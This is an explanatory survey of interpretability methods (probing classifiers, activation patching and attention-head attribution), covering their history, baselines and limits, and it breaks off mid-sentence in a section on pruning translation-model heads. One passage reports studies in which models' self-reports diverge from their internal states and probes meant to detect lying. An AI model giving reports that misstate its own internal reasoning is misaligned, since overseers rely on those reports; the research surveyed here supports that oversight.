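# Activation patching, probing classifiers and attention-head attribution: what they can and cannot establish about a model's internals

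## What is inside a language model and what the three methods measure

Probing classifiers, activation patching and attention-head attribution are methods for studying what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers apply them mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The methods belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers design the training procedure but don't specify what the model learns from it.

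Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a sentence and print every number it computes. But there are millions of these numbers, and they aren't labeled, so a researcher has to work out what they represent and which ones affect the answer.

### One sentence through a transformer

A good language model continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). If each word here is one token and the colon is another, the prompt has ten tokens. The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In OLMo 3 32B, the open model used in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), each vector has 5,120 numbers.

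That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position keeps from the bottom of the model to the top. The stream then passes through the layers, of which OLMo 3 32B has 64. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (usually called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the stream. For the position $i$ and the layer $\ell$:

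$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

(Layers also rescale the stream before they use it. For a fixed input this is close to a linear operation, and most accounts leave it out.)

An attention head copies information from one token position to another. At each position it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds up what it finds, in proportion to the weights:

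$$\text{head}_h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{OV}$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies, and the attention weights determine where it copies from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stressed that these two operations are separable, and that the heads in a layer run independently and add their results. At the final token, "is", a head might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and copy information about that city.

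The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the stream at that position into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. Researchers often credit MLPs with retrieving facts. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about Dallas at the position of "is" must have come through a head at some layer.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, $W_U$, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. And because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

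$$\text{logits} = x_n^{0} W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}\; W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{MLP}\; W_U$$

So a researcher can calculate how much any head added to the score for "Austin". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation, which is usually called direct logit attribution. It counts only direct contributions, so a head that passes "Texas" to a later MLP, which then raises the score for "Austin", may get no credit.

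Researchers call the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. For ten tokens, the 64 layers of OLMo 3 32B produce 640 activations in the residual stream, or about 3.3 million numbers. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the stream has to carry information from all of them. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so much of an activation can be left over from earlier layers.

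In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method they call circuit tracing to examine how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the Dallas prompt. According to the news summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and when the researchers replaced its internal features for "Texas" with those for "California", it answered "Sacramento".

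### Reading, intervening and assigning credit

A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the city in the prompt is in Texas. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain enough information to predict that property.

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching the output of one MLP changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France".

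Head attribution estimates how much each attention head contributes to a behaviour, either by computing what the head adds to the answer's logit or by disabling or patching the head and measuring how much the behaviour changes. A head with a large contribution may be part of the mechanism, but attribution doesn't show what the head does there.

A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A patch replaces activations while the model runs. Head attribution records a figure for each attention head, and it has the strengths and faults of whichever measurement produced those figures.

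### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone says that the model "knows" the state is Texas when it answers "Austin". That could mean any of these:

1. A classifier can decode "Texas" from the activations at the final token.
2. The model uses that information: it says "Austin" because the activations carry "Texas", and would say something else if they carried another state.
3. A particular component carries out the computation, say an MLP that takes "Texas" and produces "Austin".
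4. The model itself can report that it went by way of Texas.

Showing that a model uses information takes more evidence than showing that the information can be decoded from its activations, and showing what a component computes takes more still. Whether the model can report what it computed is a separate question, since it might compute "Texas" and be unable to say so, or say so without having computed it. Since 2016, researchers using these methods have often collected evidence for one of these claims and announced another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common errors: concluding from a probing study that a model uses information when the study shows only that the information is recoverable, and concluding from an intervention study that we know what a component does when the study shows only that it is causally relevant.

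Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Layers can transform or lose information about the input but cannot add any, so the probes were measuring how conveniently the information was laid out. A property can also be decodable without the model having learned it. In a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, the early layers alone reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. Probing studies therefore need baselines such as selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels.

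A probe can decode a property that the model does not use, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and its success describes only the activation, regardless of what later layers do with it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) works in the opposite direction from probing and measures how much each property helps to reconstruct the activations. It reports that in the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could decode phonetic information with non-trivial accuracy, although that information accounted for a negligible fraction of the variation in those layers. A model may still use a property that accounts for little of the variation, but the result shows that a good probe score is a poor guide to how prominent the property is. Hu and colleagues cite similar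 work on human vision, in which an object's category was decodable across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

Interventions can show that a component affects the model's answer, but this doesn't establish what the component computes. If the very first vector at "Dallas" is replaced with the one for "Oakland", a competent model will now answer "Sacramento". The vector is causally relevant, but it doesn't look up state capitals. It holds the name of a city, which everything downstream depends on. An intervention can also mislead by disrupting other parts of the system. Hu and colleagues recount that silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song, because the sudden silencing had upset circuits further along. To show what a component computes,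 a researcher needs to state the operation in advance and use it to predict which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.

Asking a model how it reached an answer may also fail to reveal how it did so. A model that had memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" as a single association would still name Texas when asked, because Texas is the right answer to a geography question. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, raises the same doubt about Claude's written reasoning, which might describe the steps the model took or might be a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

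There is evidence that models' reports do not always match their internal states. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites studies in which probes identified whether a statement was true more accurately than the models' own answers did, and in which models encoded whether they had written a text but failed to report it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models and found that, at the site under test, no model's reports distinguished a real alteration from a sham one. In the two models that Ferrara probed directly, a linear classifier detected the alteration. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar result for artificially induced "pain" states. These states stayed decodable up to the last layer at the position where the model gave its report, but the model did not name them.

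*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) most directly tests whether a model reports the same thing it reasons with. It looked for two small sets of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, one controlling a colour that the model states and the other a conclusion that it derives by a rule. Changing either set flipped the output it controlled and left the other output alone. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the change that flipped the colour every time also flipped the conclusion about half the time. I would not generalise the separation to all language models, but it is enough to show that a correct report does not prove what drove the reasoning.

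### What the researcher brings

All three methods reconstruct the model's workings from outside, and each reconstruction depends on choices that the researcher makes before the model runs.

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. Belinkov notes that this limits probing to properties that have labelled data and that researchers already expect to matter. The labels also give the probe an advantage over the model. Rubin and colleagues trained each of their main probes on 288 examples labelled with the right answer, while the model answered the same question with no examples. When such a probe beats the model, part of the difference comes from that training.

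Patching results also depend on the comparison input. If a researcher pairs the Dallas prompt with one about Oakland, components that represent the city or the state will differ between the two runs, and swapping them will change the answer. Components that represent the request for a capital will be nearly the same in both runs, so swapping them will do almost nothing, however much the model relies on them. If the researcher instead keeps Dallas and replaces "capital" with "governor", the pattern reverses. Both experiments would be sound, but each would reveal only part of the mechanism.

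The results also depend on the unit of analysis. A study that tests attention heads will describe its findings in terms of heads, even if the model spreads the computation across many heads or along directions that don't correspond to any single component. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against larger and smaller units. They point to work in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed. In such a case, a finding that head 7 in layer 12 produces the behaviour would hold only for one model at one point in training.

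The model's response to a given patch is a fact about the model, so the results are not arbitrary. But the researcher chooses the question and the terms of the answer. A successful reconstruction therefore does not by itself show privileged access, meaning access by the model to its own states that an outside observer lacks.

### Location in the network and location in the text

Every activation has a layer and a token position, so "location" can mean a place in the network (a layer, a head or an MLP) or a place in the text (a token or a sentence). "The model locates the change" is ambiguous unless the writer says which is meant.

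Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence at a chosen layer without changing the words, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also used a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the activation at the final token. The altered sentence is a location in the text, while the layer that received the vector and the layer the probe read from are locations in the network. The researchers chose both layers and never asked the model to identify them.

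The vector was added at layer 0 and the probe was applied at layer 24. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Adding the vector at layer 6 instead, at the same relative strength, cut the model's score to 37.7%.

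The experiment also shows that information about one part of the text can be present at another. The probe read information about an altered sentence from the final token, well after that sentence had ended, because attention had carried traces of the change forward. Finding information at a given layer and token establishes that a classifier can read it there, but the information may concern another part of the text, and a component elsewhere in the network may have produced it.

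## Reading activations with trained classifiers, 2016–2020

Alain and Bengio kept their probes as simple as a useful classifier can be. They froze a trained image classifier, took the vector $h_k$ that it computes at layer $k$, and fitted

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

to predict what the image showed. $W$ has one row per class, so the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h_k$ for each class, adds a constant from $b$, and turns the results into probabilities. Each layer had its own probe. Fitting a linear classifier this way is a convex problem, with no local optima for training to get stuck in. A poor score therefore reflects the features, or a shortage of examples, and not an unlucky training run.

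They used a photograph of a lion to illustrate why the layout of information matters. A printout of the image file's bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person needs the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape.

### What researchers took a high score to show

Researchers who worked on language were training similar classifiers by then, to find out whether a model's activations revealed the tense of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. Many of them added a hidden layer, which makes the probe a small neural network of its own (an MLP):

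$$\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine features. If a model marked plural subjects by activating exactly one of two features, a probe with a hidden layer could separate plurals from singulars, but no weighted sum of the two features could.

Belinkov collects the conclusions researchers drew from their classifiers' scores. Conneau and colleagues (2018) wrote that if the classifier succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information". Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) took low accuracy to suggest that the information was missing. They also warned that a complex probe might infer features the network doesn't use. Researchers often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

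A probe learns from labelled examples, and with enough weights and examples it can learn the task itself from any activations that preserve the input. Its score may therefore reflect the probe's own learning, though most of these readings treat it as a fact about the model. Alain and Bengio had noted the extreme case, in which a probe with too many input features might fit even random labels, making its measurements meaningless.

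### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for that worry. They probed ELMo, a language model built before transformers became standard, for the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus with about 950,000 words of training text. For the control task, they assigned each word type a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word. If "run" is assigned "adjective", it has that tag in both "a long run" and "they run". Because the tags are random, grammatical information doesn't help predict them. The probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag, so it can do no better than chance on words that weren't in its training data.

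With default settings, the probes scored as follows (accuracy in per cent, selectivity in percentage points):

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

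On new text, the linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly and the MLP probe 97.3%. With random tags, the linear probe gets 71.2% right and the MLP 92.8%. The hidden layer therefore adds 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. Size explains much of this. ELMo's activations have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags needs about 46,000 weights, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units needs more than a million. Since the MLP memorised random tags almost as well, it may have reached 97.3% by memorising which words are nouns, though these results don't prove that it did.

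To predict dependency edges, the probe has to find the word on which another word depends grammatically, as "fish" depends on "eats" in "she eats fish". The simple probe here is bilinear, which means it combines the activations of two words through a single matrix. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The MLP had no selectivity on this task, yet it beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real syntax. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract, and that researchers may sometimes want to use a constrained MLP. On parts of speech, cutting the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% and real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training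 and was the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this. On an untrained version of the network, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. The second layer's selectivity was 10.8 points higher than this, but its accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, so someone comparing accuracy alone might conclude that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

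Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Sentences rarely recur, so a probe that memorised their labels would have little chance to use those labels.

### The sentence already contains the answer

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reads linguistic structure from the activations or has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about a tag $T$ that the representation $R$ removes:

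$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before $R$ is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never be smaller than it, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this account deliberately choosing a weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

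Their next step threatens the whole enterprise. BERT, the transformer they probed, computes its activations from the sentence $S$ by a fixed rule. Assume that it never produces the same activation for two different sentences, which is a mild assumption when activations are long lists of continuous numbers. Then some function can recover the sentence from the activations. Processing can lose information but can't create it, and therefore

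$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT's activations contain as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on anything BERT has learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different activations. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on both networks. That score would measure a property of English, namely how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words.

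Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT adds to the word alone, by comparing it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits and the fastText probe 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, its probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe 0.29, which would imply that BERT held less information than the word alone, an impossible result under their own theory. They attributed it to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

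They also objected to control tasks. A probe does best on a control task by memorising a lookup table, and they saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people who learn a language memorise words too. They proposed comparing the activations with a version stripped of context instead. The two approaches differ little in practice. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz showed that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

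### How hard the information is to extract

The Basque result suggests a reply. Information can be present but inaccessible, because a model's later layers, like a probe, have limited means of extracting it. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction was sensible to study but said they knew of no attempt to define it rigorously.

At about the same time, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure based on message length. Suppose Alice has the activations $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, while Bob has only the activations. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels. If both already had a probe $p$, she could send the labels in $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits, so accurate predictions would shorten the message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must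 also include the bits needed to communicate it.

One way to include that cost is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ portions, and the first portion holds $n_1$ labels, the total is

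$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $B_k$ is the $k$-th portion and $q_{k-1}$ is the probe trained on all the portions before it. A probe that catches on from a few examples keeps the message short. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly and prunes the units that it can do without. The two codes gave similar results.

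The clearest case came from ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. An MLP probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task. Judged by accuracy, the layer therefore encodes random tags better than real ones. The word alone determines its random tag, but its part of speech can depend on the sentence, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Description length reversed this ranking, with a variational code of 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. After pruning, the probe for real tags had 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers, against 214 and 137 for random tags. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

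Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the bottom layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

I find this the best answer to Pimentel and colleagues, but the length of the code still depends on the kind of probe and the dataset, as well as on the model. A short code also doesn't prove that the model uses the property, although Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models' predictions tended to agree with properties that were easy to extract by this measure.

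### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

A probe can detect a property that a model had no use for in its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, the model gained nothing by representing it. They trained a second model on an equal number of ordinary pairs and probed both for tense, using separate sentences. With the simplest architecture, which adds up word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% on the first model and 82.4% on the second, and guessing would give 50%. They found similar results when probing for whether the subject or the object was singular.

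Most of that information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the ordinary model from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense dropped from 83.7% to 60.1%. That is still above chance, and again it made no difference whether the training data varied in tense.

One experiment used an artificial task to rule out hidden uses for the property being probed. In this task, one string "follows" from another if both start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The letter *c* appeared at random in half the strings and had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Smaller models retained less about *c* while doing the main task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity lets models retain irrelevant information.

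These were small models, and none was a transformer. A large language model trains on text of every kind, so almost any property of a sentence will help it with some of that text. But the result still shows that finding tense with a probe doesn't establish that the model used tense for a particular answer. Testing that requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

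### Random labels test the model too

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn random labels, so the control score measures the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this assumption fails. Instead of training a separate classifier, they had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, name a word's part of speech itself. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text and kept GPT-2's weights fixed.

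This prompting probe scored 94.28%, slightly above an MLP probe (94.01%) and well above a linear one (89.56%). When Li and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, the prompting probe's score fell to 13.14%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP scored 47.89% and the linear probe 38.84%. By that test, the prompting probe learns the least on its own. But on random labels, with the pretrained GPT-2, it scored 74.48%, against 69.58% for the MLP and 48.75% for the linear probe, so it had the lowest selectivity of the three.

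Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by also running the random-label task on the randomised GPT-2. The prompting probe's accuracy dropped from 74.48% to 7.66%, so most of it had depended on what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. Both classifiers also lost accuracy. They suggest that this may be because a trained prefix steers the model's existing computations from within, whereas a classifier only reads the output.

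A control score describes the probe and the model together, and low selectivity doesn't show that the probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own training. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already implied this, since the same probe memorised random tags more easily from one layer than from another. The prompting probe has a weakness too, because its prefix has many trainable parameters and can also learn from the labels.

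### Baselines for a study in 2026

A probing study now needs at least three comparisons: shuffled labels, an untrained network, and a classifier that sees only the input.

Shuffling labels is common, but it is often a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-way task, but averaged 0.332, which is chance, when the labels were shuffled. This is good evidence against a leak in the procedure. In *Excess Separability*, a study of whether activations reveal that a model saw a benchmark during training, Braun (2026) requires the check because a probe that beats chance on random labels usually indicates a mistake in scaling or splitting the data. But the check reveals little about how much a probe can memorise. Labels shuffled example by example follow no rule that could carry over to new examples, so even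 a probe that had memorised its entire training set would score at chance on the test set. Hewitt and Liang's random labels stay the same whenever a word recurs, so a probe that memorises them can use them on the test set.

The most revealing comparison for a probe is often a classifier that sees only the input. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.0% for chance and 10.6% for shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, reached 54.6%, so the model's processing can account for at most nine points of the probe's accuracy. The same check matters for probes meant to detect lying, because honest and dishonest examples may use different words.

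A harder test removes the surface cues or makes them misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with deceptive wording to test probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.09%, against about 62% for three text-only classifiers, so they had used information beyond the cues available to those classifiers. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency were scored on agreement with human grades. They beat their baseline by 0.141 on familiar data but by only 0.043 on new collections of texts, and seem to have relied on the essays' language and topic. To guard against this, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on the eighth.

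Subtracting even a sensible baseline from a probe's score can mislead. Braun simulated data with no real effect and enlarged the baseline's feature set from 96 to 1,200. With so many features to fit from the same examples, the baseline's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the comparison's false positive rate rose from 3% to 99%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest that if two probes differ by only about half a point in a pilot study, the researcher should consider that there may be no real difference.

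Probing an untrained version of a network shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture alone. For example, a probe on ELMo scored 96.3% even when the layers above its word vectors were untrained, so a high score does not by itself show that those layers learned anything relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing is one of several methods that can produce plausible findings on random networks.

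### What a failed probe shows

A probe that scores at chance shows only that this kind of classifier, trained on those examples, could not find the property at that layer and token. More examples might change the result. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy on the same model rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. A different classifier might also change it, because restricting the probe can hide information that is present but hard to extract (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). A researcher can check for this by adding a hidden layer to the probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 on one property and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes did not explain the low score. The information may also be at a layer or token that nobody probed.

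Braun treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence. Ravichander and colleagues hold that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, because a probe can succeed even when the model ignores the property. These views are compatible if linear and nonlinear probes with plenty of data fail at every layer and token. Such a failure makes it hard to believe that the model relies on the property, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack it. If the property follows from the text the model has read, Pimentel and colleagues' proof implies that the activations contain the information, and the probes have shown only that it is hard to extract.

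## Attention maps and removable heads, 2019

Reading attention weights requires no trained probe, because the model computes them whenever it runs. Each weight belongs to one token and the weights sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility for the answer. If someone shades the words of a film review by their weights and "waste" is darkest, the picture seems to explain why the model classified the review as negative.

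In a transformer, a head computes its weights from a query vector $q_i$ for the position that is reading and a key vector $k_j$ for each position it can read from:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key match, and $d$ is the length of the two vectors.

### Do the weights explain the prediction?

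Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, put the heatmaps to the test. Most of their models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. This gives a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages the vectors, using weights $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the average:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

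"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, with the attention held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the prediction changes. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.37. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. On nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

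Next they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and substituted other attention weights. In one negative review, the model put heavy weight on "waste" and predicted 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For the same review, the search found weights that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts in every dataset, though it did much worse on patients whom the model identified as diabetic, probably because a few words determine the prediction in those cases.

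The likely reason is that the vector at a word's position also contains information about other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good", so a high weight on that vector doesn't mean the word "movie" mattered. Jain and Wallace's own results fit this account. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between words, so a heatmap over words has the same problem above the first layer.

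In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the correlation results were convincing but disputed the substitutions. A model learns its attention weights and its vectors together, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately. For an average IMDb review of 179 tokens, their search could adjust 179 weights to keep one output steady. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights.

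Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained one. Their second LSTM, $a$, learned to match the predictions of the original, $b$, while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions differ, and the second measures how far the attention differs. On film reviews, the new model scored an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms). Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. So models with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions, although the attention weights could vary less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

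In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, using preset word weights. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial LSTM's weights. The original model's weights evidently hold information about which words matter for the task. But like a successful probe, this result doesn't show whether the original model classified a particular review as negative because of the word it weighted most.

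Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained LSTMs with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped this dataset and the sports posts from later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That is reasonable, but a heatmap from the news model would have looked as convincing as any other, and it would not have shown that the weights hardly mattered.

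The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients are not a ground truth, that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations, that a model might be unlikely to produce their substituted weights, and that a prediction can have several good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that very different weights can yield the same predictions, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model reached its answer. They thought attention could still offer a plausible account, one that makes sense to a person, and that its faithfulness varied with the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants to rank input words should use attention at all, when methods such as gradients exist for that purpose.

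These were small classifiers with one attention layer. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried something similar on small generative transformers. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which increased attention to those tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the effects in two other models were harmful or mixed. The evidence is fairly weak, since the average weight on such a token in LLaMA-3.2-1B rose only from 0.011 to 0.014, and they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back.

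### Removing heads from translation models

A transformer can have hundreds of heads, and a heatmap doesn't show which of them the model needs. In May 2019 two groups published studies in which they removed heads and checked how well the model still worked.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoder of a translation model, the half that reads the source sentence. It had six layers of eight heads. They found three kinds of head with a recognisable pattern:

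- Positional heads put their largest weight on the word just before or just after, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads pick out a grammatically related word more often than a rule based on typical distance would. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head went from a subject to its verb 70% of the time, against 45% for the rule.
- One head in the first layer favours the rarest words in the sentence.

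To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

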